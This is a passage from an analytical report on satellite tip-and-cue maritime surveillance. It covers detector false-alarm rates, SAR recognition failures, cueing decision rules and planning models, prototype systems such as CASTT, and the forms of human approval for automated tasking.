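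A calibrated score can also become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a model is calibrated on a test set in which half the ships are of interest. A score of 0.9 there means nine correct alerts for every false one. In the 10,000-ship example, irrelevant ships outnumber ships of interest by 999 to 1. If each group looks the same as it did in the test set, the ratio of correct to false alerts at that score becomes 9 to 999, so a ship that scores 0.9 has about a 0.9 percent chance of being of interest.

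Calibration also drifts with time. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) found this with intercepted ship signals in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*. The researchers used one recording session at the Istanbul Strait to train a network to tell ships' transmitters apart by small hardware differences, and built a detector that flags any transmitter that matches none of the known ships. On recordings made at least ten days later, the original threshold would have given a false-alarm rate of 20.9 percent. They reset it using the first quarter of the later traffic from known ships, and the rate fell to 5.3 percent with a detection probability of 88.8 percent. This correction needs signals from ships whose identity is certain, which an agency monitoring a hostile coast may not have.

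### New places and viewing angles

For more than 25 years, the main test of vehicle recognition in radar images has been MSTAR, an American set of images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 percent of these images. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argues that high scores on MSTAR don't show that the problem is solved, because its images were taken under ideal conditions. The paper introduces a harder dataset of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone in settings that ranged from bare soil to a city.

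To investigate what the networks were recognising, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the vehicle in every image in both datasets, then trained and tested a network on the ground around it. On MSTAR, the network identified the missing vehicle from a narrow frame of ground 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, the figure was 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. The training and test images shared the same surroundings, so the network could learn to associate a patch of ground with a vehicle.

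That shortcut fails in a new place. Shaya trained a network on vehicles on sand and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on fresh images from the training locations and 22.8 percent in the new ones. Removing the background from all the images raised accuracy in the new locations to 30.8 percent, so the background explained only part of the failure. A network that other researchers had prepared using about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8 percent. This is a single-author preprint, but the official results for the same test range from 12.9 to 33.6 percent, so other networks also score poorly.

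Viewing angle had a similarly large effect. Accuracy was 83 to 89 percent when the radar looked down at an angle used in training. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Training on more angles did not help if the total number of training images stayed the same.

Shaya also tested a library of training images that covered the new angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. The network mostly mistook those few for types that the library did cover at that angle. At a 45-degree gap, it named them correctly 9 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when the library had no images of any type at that angle. Intelligence agencies could easily face this problem, because they are likely to have the fewest images of an adversary's newest equipment.

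There is less evidence about ships under changed conditions. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) benchmarks six pretrained models on images from a different dataset and on ship types missing from the training data. It notes that researchers do not yet understand well how such models behave under realistic changes like these.

### The Delft study of tilted cameras

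Viewing angle is especially important in cross-cueing because the second satellite rarely passes directly over the target and usually has to tilt its camera. Duursma (2026) simulated the effect in *Laying the Foundation for AI-Based Tip and Cue*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In the simulation, a satellite with a wide view leads and a high-resolution satellite follows a few minutes behind. The targets are whales, which are small, mobile and visible only briefly.

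No such mission existed to supply real images. ESA Φ-lab, the European Space Agency group that hosted the project, says the work used rendering software to redraw straight-down satellite photographs as a tilted camera would record them. At a tilt, each pixel covers more ground, so a whale takes up fewer pixels. Sunlight reflecting off the waves can also hide a whale or look like one.

Duursma trained four detectors on images with different degrees of realism. Duursma first validated each detector on images like those it was trained on, then tested it on realistic tilted images from two locations absent from training. The scores below are average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and would be 1 for a perfect detector.

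| Training images | Validation score | Realistic test score |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic angle and light | 0.894 | 0.757 |
| Realistic light only | 0.942 | 0.731 |
| Realistic angle only | 0.927 | 0.656 |
| Neither | 0.967 | 0.434 |

The detector with the best validation score did worst on the realistic test, so a buyer who saw only the validation scores would have chosen the wrong one. The best threshold for the most realistic detector also changed, from 0.380 on the validation images to 0.296 on the test images. Duursma points out that an operator would not know the second number.

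The most realistic detector missed more whales when the tilt exceeded about 40 degrees, while its precision stayed roughly steady. A steeply tilted second look that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. Duursma suggests about 25 degrees as a safer limit, because the redrawn images had black borders at steeper angles, which left less sea to search and probably inflated the scores.

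The detector's score also varied by location. It scored 0.887 on images from one of the new locations and 0.684 on images from the other, Auckland, where the satellite images were less detailed. In a separate run that included Auckland in the training data, it scored 0.935 there. That score is inflated because the detector was tested on images it had trained on, but it suggests that much of the earlier difficulty came from not having trained on images from Auckland.

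In three runs of the full simulation, one pair of satellites confirmed an average of about 51 whales a day, compared with 44 for 16 high-resolution satellites that looked only straight down. Duursma leaves a machine-learning detector on the leading satellite to future work, so these figures do not show how the pair would perform if a real detector sent the second satellite after false tips.

### From a benchmark to an operational false-alarm rate

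Even a realistic benchmark may not measure false alarms. Every image in Shaya's main tests contains a vehicle, and the network only has to classify it. The network can mistake a bus for a truck, but these tests can't show how often it would report a vehicle in an empty field.

Benchmarks that include empty scenes often still make targets too common. Goudemant and colleagues kept only 30 percent of the tiles without vessels, so that empty water would not dominate the training. As a result, 47 percent of their test tiles contained a vessel, compared with 24 percent of the tiles in an average full scene. The full scenes also showed busy waters. A tile of open sea might produce fewer false alarms than a tile of cluttered harbour, but it would also produce far fewer true detections, so the 86 percent precision they measured cannot be assumed to hold there.

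The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless objects. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates software meant to detect disguised uncrewed craft by checking whether a boat moves as its apparent type should. The software's false-alarm rate was 4.9 percent across all encounters but 12.3 percent for recreational boats. At those rates, 1,000 harmless boats would trigger 49 false alerts with the test's mix of traffic, and 123 if all were recreational, as they might be outside a marina. The study recommends setting alert thresholds based on local harmless traffic.

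Researchers also count false alarms in different units. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025) describes a radar detector whose threshold comes from a chosen probability of false alarm for each pixel. If that probability were one in a million, an image 10,000 pixels square, which has 100 million pixels, would contain about 100 false alarms. A collection manager needs the number of false ships, which would be lower if the software ignored isolated pixels.

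To measure the operational rate, an agency would have to run the detector on ordinary traffic in the area where it will be used, then check the alerts. Establishing a very low rate takes a lot of traffic. If the detector raised no false alerts on 3,000 harmless ships, and each ship was an independent test, the agency could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 0.1 percent. With a rate of 0.1 percent and a detection probability of 90 percent, about half the alerts in the 10,000-ship example would still be false.

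## How a detection becomes a collection request

A detector's alert gives a score, a label and some pixels, which is not enough to point a camera. To turn it into a cue, staff or software must locate the object, predict where it will be, list the sensors that could see it in time and estimate what each would add. They then rank the request against existing work and send the cue if it ranks high enough.

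Flanagan, Lungulescu and Richey (2024), in *Rethinking Collection Management to Better Track Mobile Targets*, divide this work between an orchestrator and a scheduler. They work for MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. The orchestrator decides when and where another collection would be most useful, and the scheduler assigns a sensor to make it. Either can be a person, a program or a mixture of both. In the cable example, the orchestrator would decide that the unknown ship needs a sharp optical picture within two hours, and the scheduler would pick the satellite and the pass.

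The paper proposes this split as a reform because a single scheduler for every sensor and moving target would become too complicated. If an orchestrator follows the targets, the scheduler needs only the type, location, time and priority of each collection. The paper does not report a trial.

### Finding a sensor that can see the ship in time

Locating the object means converting pixels or a bearing into coordinates and estimating the error. A radar image may place a ship to within tens of metres, an error that hardly matters if the second camera's frame is 5 kilometres wide. A long-range signals bearing can be off by several kilometres, so the ship could be outside a frame centred on the estimate. The orchestrator would then need a sensor with a wider field of view or a second bearing.

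The ship's position also becomes less certain over time, at a rate that depends on what the ship is doing. Flanagan and colleagues say that a ship in port needs only an occasional check that it is still there. A ship sailing straight across open ocean needs somewhat more frequent checks, and one manoeuvring in heavy traffic may need frequent checks by several kinds of sensor.

Software then lists the sensors that could observe the ship. It calculates each satellite's path and finds the times when the ship's predicted position will be within view. It removes optical cameras at night, sensors with too little detail, and any satellite that would have to tilt too far. It also allows time to send the command and download the image, since a satellite that passes over the ship in ten minutes can't photograph it on that pass if it can't receive the command for an hour.

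Flanagan and colleagues plan roughly the next 60 minutes according to which sensors the scheduler knows are free. For later passes, the orchestrator prepares a series of time windows with conditions attached, such as "if the ship has left the cable by 14:00, search the shipping lane to the north". The scheduler reserves capacity but chooses the sensor, time and aim point only when the conditions occur. The drawback is that if the ship goes somewhere else, the owners will have held sensors in reserve for nothing.

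### When a cue is worth sending

Once there is a camera that can see the ship, the orchestrator needs a reason to use it. A simple rule is to send the cue if

*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the detection is real, *d* is the chance that the second sensor sees a real target, *V* is the value of a confirmed observation, and *c* is the value of the collection the cue would displace. The rule multiplies *p* and *d* because the picture is useful only if the ship is of interest and the camera sees it.

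The detector in the 10,000-ship example had a precision of about 8.3 percent, so *p* is 0.083. If *d* is 0.9, *p* × *d* is about 0.075, and *V* must be more than about 13 times *c*. If the camera would otherwise photograph a port, confirming a ship of interest must be worth more than about 13 port photographs. With the stricter detector, whose precision was 47 percent, it must be worth more than about 2.4 port photographs.

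Delay lowers *d*, which raises the threshold. The table below uses the average forecast errors that Weissman and colleagues reported and a camera frame 5 kilometres square. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve in every direction and that the camera recognises 90 percent of the ships of interest in its frame.

| Age of last position | Average error | Chance ship is in frame | *d* | *V* must exceed |
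|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 km | 93% | 0.84 | 14 × *c* |
| 2 hours | 2.8 km | 54% | 0.49 | 25 × *c* |
| 6 hours | 7.2 km | 11% | 0.10 | 118 × *c* |

A cue worth sending at noon may therefore not be worth sending at six, even though the detection is just as likely to be real.

The displaced collection can also be worth very little. If the camera would have been idle over empty sea, *c* is close to zero and almost any cue qualifies. If it can photograph the port on its next pass instead, *c* is only the value lost to the delay.

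The rule *p* × *d* × *V* counts only confirmed targets, so it leaves out the benefit of ruling a ship out. A photograph showing that the ship is a harmless freighter might save a patrol boat a trip. An orchestrator could add a term for this, equal to the chance of clearing a harmless ship times the value of doing so, which would make a cue with a low *p* easier to justify.

A harder problem is that *V* and *c* have to be on the same scale, which means deciding, for example, how many port photographs a suspected saboteur is worth. According to Flanagan and colleagues, several attempts in the United States to define a common measure of intelligence value have led agencies to agree only on a general list of national priorities.

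### How much a second look would reveal

Many designers of sensor-management software avoid setting a value for every target. They score each possible look by its expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty it should remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of yes, the entropy is:

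*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the look:

gain = *H*(*p*) − [*q* × *H*(*p*₊) + (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₋)]

In this formula, *q* is the probability that the second sensor reports a ship of interest, *p*₊ is the probability that the ship is of interest after such a report, and *p*₋ is the probability that it is of interest after a negative report.

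Take the same ship, with *p* at 0.083, and a second sensor that confirms 90 percent of real cases and 5 percent of false ones. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The entropy before the look is 0.41 bits.
2. The chance of a positive report is 0.083 × 0.9 + 0.917 × 0.05, or about 12 percent.
3. A positive report raises the probability to 0.0747 / 0.1206, or 62 percent, with an entropy of 0.96 bits.
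4. A negative report lowers the probability to 0.9 percent, with an entropy of 0.08 bits.
5. The average entropy after the look is 0.12 × 0.96 + 0.88 × 0.08, or about 0.18 bits.

The gain is therefore about 0.23 bits. A positive report leaves the staff less certain than before, because they started out fairly sure that the ship was harmless and now it could easily be either. The gain comes from the negative reports, which are much more common and leave little doubt that the ship is harmless. So here the measure mostly rewards clearing harmless ships, a benefit that the basic decision rule ignores.

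Information gain doesn't measure whether the answer matters. Suppose the same camera could instead check whether a certain freighter is carrying containers, a 50-50 question of mild commercial interest. In invented units, the value of confirming the suspicious ship is 100 and the value of confirming the containers is 10.

| | Ship near the cable | Freighter |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| *V* | 100 | 10 |
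| Expected information gain | 0.23 bits | 0.62 bits |
| *p* × *d* × *V* | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Collecting on the freighter would provide almost three times as much information because the result is harder to predict. But if the collection that a cue would displace is worth 5, only the cue for the ship near the cable is worth sending.

Sensor management researchers know about this problem. In their survey *Sensor management*, Hero and Cochran (2011) note that a chemical sensor's best measurement for determining whether a substance is explosive may be a poor one for identifying which explosive it is. In principle, each goal needs its own measure of value. Hero and Cochran describe information gain as a proxy that gives up some of that precision for simplicity and robustness. de Groot, Krasnov and Yarovoy, in *Mission-driven Sensor Management based on Expected-Utility and Prospect Objectives*, object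 that such measures do not necessarily describe a mission's goals.

One compromise is to count only the uncertainty that matters. Katsilieris, Driessen and Yarovoy (2015) choose the look that leaves the least uncertainty about how threatening a target is. Under that measure, uncertainty about the freighter's containers would count for almost nothing.

The case for using information gain is mostly empirical. Hero and Kreucher (2008), in *Information Theoretic Approaches to Sensor Management*, call the idea of always picking the most informative sensor a "folk theorem". Many studies have found that it works, but Aoki, Bagchi and colleagues, in *A theoretical look at information-driven sensor management criteria*, consider the theoretical justifications inconclusive or debatable. The approach should work best when the targets are about equally important, as when a radar tracks a dozen similar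 aircraft, but intelligence targets differ much more in importance.

### Ranking the request and sending the cue

Flanagan and colleagues propose combining information gain with importance. They start with the target's place on the national priority list, then adjust it for how critical the target is at that moment and how much the collection is expected to reveal. Their example is a mobile missile launcher taking on fuel. Another look can wait if the launcher is at its base before an announced exercise, but the same activity should move it up the list if an attack seems likely.

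This requires converting the priority list into numbers, so that an urgent, revealing look at a moderately important target could go ahead of a routine look at a very important one. The paper does not propose these numbers, and agencies have failed to agree on them.

The finished cue gives the predicted area, the time window, the kind of sensor and the rank. If the best sensor belongs to a different collection management authority, that authority has to approve the cue. Flanagan and colleagues warn that by the time approval comes, "the target is likely gone". They propose that authorities approve collection strategies in advance.

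Some developers say their software can already send the request itself. A flyer for Riverside Research's *Analytic Orchestration* describes a prototype that receives a detection from a wide-view sensor, selects the best collection option and automatically sends a tasking message to a commercial satellite company. The flyer gives no results, so it shows only what the developer intended.

### Planning more than one look ahead

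The best look now may also depend on what the sensors will be able to see later. If cloud will cover the ship near the cable in an hour but a slightly more interesting ship will still be visible, it may make sense to photograph the ship near the cable first.

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the planner cannot directly observe the true state of the world, such as where every ship is. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The planner assigns a probability to every possible state, together called its belief, and chooses the actions expected to earn the most reward over time.

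Chong, Kreucher and Hero (2009), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Approximations for Adaptive Sensing*, describe how each look changes the belief. First, Bayes' rule reweights every possible state *x* by how well it explains the sensor's report *y* after action *a*:

new belief in *x* = *P*(*y* | *x*, *a*) × old belief in *x* / sum of the same product over all states

This calculation raised the ship's probability from 8 to 62 percent. A movement model then spreads the probabilities out to allow for where the ship may have gone since. The planner uses the result to choose the next look.

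An exact solution has to account for every possible sequence of looks and reports. With 16 places to look and a yes-or-no report each time, there are 32 possibilities per look and more than 33 million for five looks. Software therefore uses approximations. The simplest is a greedy planner, which picks the best next look without considering later ones.

Chong and colleagues compared greedy planning with planning that looks ahead, using a simulation with two moving targets and a row of 16 cells. The sensor could take three looks at each time step. It detected a target in 90 percent of looks at an occupied cell and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of looks at an empty one. After the first step, an obstruction hid the area around one of the targets for three steps. The greedy planner, which scored looks by information gain, divided its looks equally between the two targets. The planners that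 looked ahead concentrated on the target that was about to disappear, so they could better estimate where it would be when it reappeared.

Over 10,000 runs, the planners that looked ahead had a lower average tracking error than the greedy planner, mainly because the greedy planner lost a target more often. One look-ahead planner used a shortcut that compared each look's value now with its value later, and it needed about 5 times as much computing as the greedy planner. Another simulated 25 possible futures and needed about 125 times as much, but did no better than the shortcut.

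Extra sensing modes can make up for a planner's failure to look ahead if their blind spots are unrelated. In another simulation, Chong and colleagues gave the planner up to ten modes, each with its own blind spots. The greedy planner gradually caught up as modes were added, because when one mode could not see a cell, another usually could. But when the researchers simulated five realistic modes, including optical, infrared and radar, bad weather affected several of them at once, and looking ahead helped about as much as it had with only two independent modes.

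Greedy planning also has a mathematical guarantee. Hero and Cochran report a proof that, under certain conditions, it gathers at least half as much information as the best possible plan, however far ahead that plan looks. One condition is that measurement errors are independent of each other. The guarantee covers the amount of information rather than its value, so a greedy planner could meet it and still spend its time on low-value targets such as freighters.

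Researchers are still extending this approach. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025), for example, presents a way to look ahead with several sensors and several targets at once. Most of these models assume that targets do not react to being observed, but a captain who spots a surveillance aircraft may well change course. In 2011, Hero and Cochran found very few fundamental results on how well sensor management performs against an adversary.

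### A tip-and-cue system in simulation

Weissman and colleagues joined these steps into one automated system, from the first alert to a written report on the resulting image. Part of the test used ships whose broadcast position was more than 3 kilometres from the forecast. The software gives each of these tips a priority score from 0 to 1:

*s* = 0.5 × (1 − 3 / error in km) + 0.5 × urgency

Urgency depends on how far ahead the system can reliably forecast that ship's position. The team set this to three hours for every ship, which makes urgency about 0.42 if the formula uses natural logarithms. A ship 6 kilometres from its forecast position would then score 0.46, and one 30 kilometres away would score 0.66.

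The score becomes a utility function, which gives the value of a picture taken at time *t*:

*u*(*t*) = *s* × *ψ*(*t*)

For these ships, *ψ*(*t*) is *e* to the power −0.2*t*, with *t* in hours since the alert, so a picture taken three hours after the alert is worth 55 percent as much as an immediate one. For fixed locations, the researchers used a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a chosen time.

This is simpler than the basic decision rule. The score measures how far the ship is from its forecast position, not how likely it is to be doing something suspicious or how valuable the information would be. A ship that has gone 30 kilometres off course to avoid a storm would outrank one that has moved 6 kilometres off course towards a cable.

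The scheduler then looks for the set of pictures with the highest total utility. Each picture must fall within a period when a satellite can see the target. Two pictures by the same satellite must also be far enough apart for it to take the first and turn to the second. The scheduler works in stages:

1. It ranks the cues by their highest possible utility, by how little their opportunities overlap with those of other cues, or by a mixture of both.
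2. It gives each cue its best available time, then shifts the times in small steps to raise total utility and reduce conflicts. If a step moves a picture outside its permitted period, the software moves it back to the nearest allowed time.
3. If conflicts remain, it tries a shorter list of the top-ranked cues. It repeats this with different lengths to find the longest list that works.
4. It goes through the cues it left out and adds back any that still fit.

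This finds a good schedule but does not guarantee the best one, because a series of small steps can stop at a schedule that only a larger change would improve.

The test covered an area off the US East Coast on 30 March 2024. Only 4 of the 104 cues came from real ship broadcasts. The researchers made up the other 100 by choosing random locations, priorities and times. They simulated three real commercial satellites using archived orbital data. Each passed over the area once, for 80 to 87 seconds, between about 3 and 4 p.m. local time.

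Of the 104 cues, 85 had a useful opportunity. The scheduler scheduled 81 to 83 of them, depending on how it initially ranked them. Total utility ranged only from 8.96 to 8.98. The version that scheduled the most pictures did not have the highest utility, because an extra picture can add less utility than better timing for the others.

Weissman and colleagues scheduled at least 95 percent of the feasible cues, but under generous conditions. They allowed 100 percent cloud cover and set the maximum tilt at 90 degrees, so neither cloud nor viewing angle ruled anything out. In Duursma's whale study, the detector missed more targets at tilts above about 40 degrees. Weissman and colleagues also did not compare their scheduler with another one, so it is unclear how much their method contributed to the result.

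The researchers illustrated the final steps with a tip about a container ship, the *HMM Garnet*. They found that the European satellite Sentinel-2 had passed over at a suitable time, and they gave its image to a model that describes pictures in words. The image and the ship's broadcasts were real, but Sentinel-2 would have passed over without the system, and no satellite took a picture in response to a cue.

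### CASTT and the missing ship

The Cloud-based Automated Satellite Tactical TCPED system (CASTT) has gone further by ordering real images. Dhingra, Kearns and colleagues describe the system in *Closed-Loop Satellite Planning and Scheduling for Low-Latency Data Collection* (2025), a SpaceOps conference paper. They work for Auria, the Colorado company that developed CASTT with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, so the paper is a vendor's account of its own product.

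A user sets up a mission, such as watching a port for a particular ship. Planning software compares the pictures that seven commercial satellite operators could take on factors such as cost, resolution and expected information, and decides which to buy. Another program sends the order. When the image arrives, a detector from the company Chooch looks for ships, and Auria's software compares the result with the port's usual pattern. If everything is normal, CASTT orders the next routine picture. If the ship is missing, it orders a picture of another place where the ship is likely to be.

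In MITRE's terms, CASTT does the orchestrator's job and part of the scheduler's, since it selects a particular collection but the satellite operator still has to carry it out. If the ship is not where it should be, the version that Dhingra and colleagues describe tries a location that someone has listed in advance. This is simpler than choosing follow-up collections by how much they should reduce uncertainty, which is how they say CASTT works.

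An alert about a missing ship can also be false because the detector failed to see a ship that was there. The network that Goudemant and colleagues tested missed 17 percent of vessels even at its lower threshold. If Chooch's detector missed as many and CASTT acted on a single image, CASTT would send a satellite to look elsewhere after about one in six images of a ship in its usual berth. CASTT uses the detector's error rates to update its estimate of whether a ship is present, which could prevent some of these mistakes, but the paper does not report how many remain.

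In the demonstration, the first picture did not show the expected ship. CASTT ordered a picture of a different port, and the detector found the ship there. Setting up the mission was the only manual step. The satellite pictures and the connections to the operators were real, so the demonstration is good evidence that software can turn one image into an order for another without a person handling the request. But it is a single success that the developer chose, and the places and dates were removed. The paper does not report how long the second picture took or how often the system had searched for ships that were not missing.

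Dhingra and colleagues studied delays separately. CASTT's processing, excluding the collection, takes less than 5 seconds. To estimate the rest of the delay, they simulated a request every hour for a week, using the operators' real orbits but giving every satellite the same sensor. For each request, they found the earliest chance to send the command, take the picture and receive it. The median total was 85 minutes when CASTT could choose among all seven operators, compared with 141 minutes for the best single operator.

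The real order system was much slower. Every hour for two weeks, the team checked which pictures of three targets they could order from one of the operators, and recorded the latest time at which each picture could still be ordered. The median deadline was 32 to 48 hours before collection, depending on the target, and the shortest was almost 7 hours. In 32 hours, a ship making 15 knots could travel almost 900 kilometres. These figures are not directly comparable with the simulated ones, which also include delivery.

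A more responsive contract could shorten that wait, and the time a person takes to approve a cue would then matter more. A half-hour review would add about a third to the 85-minute simulated median, but it would usually make little difference when the deadline is 32 hours before collection.

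## What it means for a human to approve tasking

An officer who approves a cue may be making any of four judgments: that the detection is credible, that the look is worth the resources it would use, that the collection is lawful, or that the officer has authority over the sensor. Each judgment requires different information, often held by different people. A vendor's claim that "a human approves every cue" therefore leaves unclear which of these judgments the human was able to make.

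### Four questions behind one approval

To judge whether a detection is credible, an analyst needs the radar image, the detector's score and a record of how often the detector has been right in these waters. The score alone can mislead when ships of interest are rare.

To judge what other collection a tasking would displace, the approver needs to know the rest of the schedule. A collection manager usually knows it but may not be trained to read radar images, while the analyst who can read them may never see the schedule.

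A lawful first detection does not make the follow-up collection lawful, because lawfulness depends on where the target is, who it is and which sensor will respond. Photographing a foreign freighter on the high seas raises few legal problems, but different rules apply if the freighter enters an American port or if the follow-up intercepts a crew member's email.

Authority to approve tasking depends on the organisation. An analyst can be correct about the ship, the schedule and the law and still lack the authority to redirect another agency's satellite.

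Suppose the duty officer has authority over the camera but sees only one line of text, "Probable vessel of interest, 0.9". By clicking "approve", the officer authorizes the use of the camera and perhaps judges it worth the cost, but accepts the detection without checking it. If the ship turns out to be a drilling platform, the log will still show that a human approved the cue.

### Before, during or after the collection

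Under per-cue approval, the sensor stays on its plan until a person accepts the cue. With a veto window, tasking goes ahead unless a person stops it within a set time, such as ten minutes. Under standing approval, a person approves a rule in advance and the machine tasks sensors within the rule's limits. Review afterwards can accompany any of these, but it is not really approval because the collection has already happened.

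| | Credible? | Worth the cost? | Lawful? | Authority over the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-cue approval | Yes, if the approver sees the evidence | Yes, if the approver sees what the cue displaces | Yes, if the approver knows the facts and the rules | Yes |
| Veto window | Only if someone looks in time | Only if someone looks in time | Weakly, because silence is not a legal finding | Only if the sensor's owner agreed to the window |
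| Standing approval | On average, from the detector's error rates | Through priorities and caps | For kinds of target and area, but not for unexpected facts | Yes, if every owner agreed |
| Review afterwards | Yes, often with better evidence | Yes, but the sensor time is gone | Yes, but only after any breach | Yes, but only after any breach |

Per-cue approval and a veto window can show the same officer the same image, but the outcomes differ if the officer is busy or asleep. An unanswered cue lapses under per-cue approval but goes ahead under a veto window. With a ten-minute window, no cue waits longer than ten minutes, but every cue waits the full ten unless someone can release it early.

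A commander who gives standing approval to a rule judges its false-alarm rate instead of each ship. In the 10,000-ship example, if the rule were to photograph every ship the stricter detector flags, slightly more than half the pictures would be of harmless ships. A commander might reasonably accept that rate, but only if someone has measured it and shown it to them.

That measurement has to come from later review. The reviewer has the second picture, which the approver did not have, and can count how many cues led to something useful. Without this review, the people who approved the rule would not know whether the detector had become less accurate since then.

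The common labels for human control don't distinguish these forms well. Flanagan and colleagues use "human in the loop" for a process that people carry out, "human out of the loop" for one that a machine carries out, and "human on the loop" for a mixture. Other writers often use "on the loop" for a person who supervises a machine and can intervene. So a system described as "on the loop" might have a veto window, standing approval or something else.

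### The argument for standing approval

The argument runs as follows:

1. Targets move, so a detection goes out of date.
2. Approving each cue takes time.
3. A look that comes too late misses the target.
4. Per-cue approval therefore wastes some cues that were worth sending.
5. A rule approved in advance can answer the approver's four questions well enough.
6. The looks it saves are worth more than the bad cues it lets through.

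If all six premises hold for a given kind of target, standing approval is better for it. The argument usually relies on the speed of ships and missile launchers, but the last two premises are harder to establish.

The effect of delay can be large. If a ship may have gone in any direction since the detection, it is somewhere inside a circle with this area:

area = π × (speed × time)²

At 20 knots, a ship covers about 37 kilometres an hour.

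| Delay | Farthest distance | Search area | 5-km camera frames needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.2 km | 120 km² | at least 5 |
| 60 minutes | 37 km | 4,310 km² | at least 173 |

The delay is 6 times as long, so the search area is 36 times as large. An operator might spare five frames to search for an important ship, but not 173.

This is close to a worst case. A ship that stays in a shipping lane is much easier to predict, and land rules out some directions. The growth also depends on the starting error. If a signals bearing placed the ship only to within 3.5 kilometres, both circles are larger and the area grows about 18 times instead of 36.

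Approval is also only part of the total delay. If the satellite needs another hour to reach the ship after approval, the detection is 70 minutes old with the quick approval and 120 minutes old with the slow one. The search area is then only about three times as large with the slow approval. The argument is therefore strongest when a sensor is already overhead, such as one on a drone or an aircraft, and weakest when the satellite's orbit causes most of the wait.

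There is little public evidence on how long approval takes. Flanagan and colleagues call getting a request through another authority's approval process "a lengthy ordeal" but do not say how long it takes. Lt. Gen. David Miller, then head of the US Space Force's operations command, said the force would not support anything that delayed data to commanders. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), replied that commands were not complaining to him about its timelines. Collins (2026) reports both remarks in *How NRO, NGA & Space Force Finally Settled Their Commercial ISR Dispute*. Each man was defending his own organisation, and neither gave figures.

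The best-documented delay is in purchasing. *National Security Space* (2026), an August audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examines the Space Force's Tactical Surveillance, Reconnaissance and Tracking (TacSRT) programme, which buys reports from commercial satellite companies on events such as forest fires and population movements. Priority, urgent and emergency requests should generally produce a report in under 72 hours. But after lawyers objected to the old payment method, contracting officers had to confirm that each price was fair, and officials expected a purchase to take four to six weeks.

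The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the contract, responded in December 2025 with something very like standing approval. It approved three categories of purchase in advance, each with a cost limit:

- Low cost covers analysis of existing or free images, with no 72-hour deadline.
- Medium cost covers 1 to 20 acquired images and can include delivery within 72 hours.
- High cost covers more than 20 acquired images and can include delivery within 24 hours.

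According to GAO, Space Force officials thought that recent measures had eased the delay. This is reasonable evidence that an organisation can replace case-by-case checks with limits set in advance. But those checks concerned prices, and past purchases are a good guide to a fair price but a worse guide to what a ship near a cable will do next.

### MITRE's pre-approved strategies

Flanagan and colleagues apply the same idea to sensors. They propose a library of small collection strategies, each for one combination of target type, activity and surroundings. An entry for a frigate in routine transit across open ocean, for example, would specify the kinds of sensor, the priority and how often to look, and would cap the share of sensor capacity that one target could take.

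A tasking authority would then choose which targets to support and how closely to follow them, such as ten vessels in port and five in transit. It would approve loose limits on collection instead of the use of a particular satellite at a particular time. Software could adjust collection within those limits and add lower-priority targets once it had met the requirements for the others.

Flanagan and colleagues answer the objection that nobody can write a rule for every case by arguing that the relevant scenarios and useful combinations of sensors are limited, so planners can list them. This may be true of a destroyer crossing the Atlantic, but it is less convincing for sabotage, because a saboteur will try to look like ordinary traffic and may use a kind of ship that nobody listed.

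A better reply is that a rule can limit the damage from cases its authors did not foresee. For the cable, a commander might approve this one:

- **Target:** any ship longer than 100 metres that radar detects and that matches no identity broadcast.
- **Area:** within 5 kilometres of the cable, outside any country's territorial waters.
- **Sensor time:** at most four pictures a day from one camera, and never in place of a top-priority collection.
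- **Expiry:** 14 days after approval.

This rule can use at most 56 pictures, even if every detection is false. Before signing, the commander can compare that with taking 56 pictures of a port instead. The area limit excludes some legally sensitive places, and the expiry date means someone has to review the rule.

But these limits restrict the consequences of mistakes without making the detections more credible. A freighter that has broken down and lost power to its transmitter would fit the rule, and the software could photograph it four times a day while a real saboteur went unphotographed. An adversary who learned the cap could also use it up each morning with harmless ships. CSIS expects adversaries to develop ways of fooling algorithms into misclassifying data, and a fixed rule is easier for them to study than one that changes.

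Circumstances can also change. If an earthquake hits a nearby coast on the third day, the camera may be more useful there, so a person or another rule has to be able to suspend the cable watch. Flanagan and colleagues allow for strategies that switch on, switch off or adapt when conditions change, but someone still has to choose those conditions.

They sensibly recommend starting with a trial on commercial ships, using commercial satellites and ships' broadcasts, then moving to government systems and harder targets. They would set the first limits by modelling and correct them with operational results. Until someone publishes such a trial, the claim that a small library would cover most cases remains untested.

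### The 2020 CSIS proposal

In its 2020 brief, CSIS imagined a similar division of labour for the whole US intelligence community. National leaders would set requirements centrally, while the choice of target and sensor would be decentralised. CSIS suggested this could make collection more adaptable and save the most capable sensors for the work that needs them.

For the cable, the centre would decide that protecting undersea infrastructure ranks above counting freighters in foreign ports. Software closer to the sensors would decide to photograph this ship and choose the satellite. The centre therefore answers part of the cost question and perhaps the authority question. Because it never sees the detections, it cannot judge whether they are credible.

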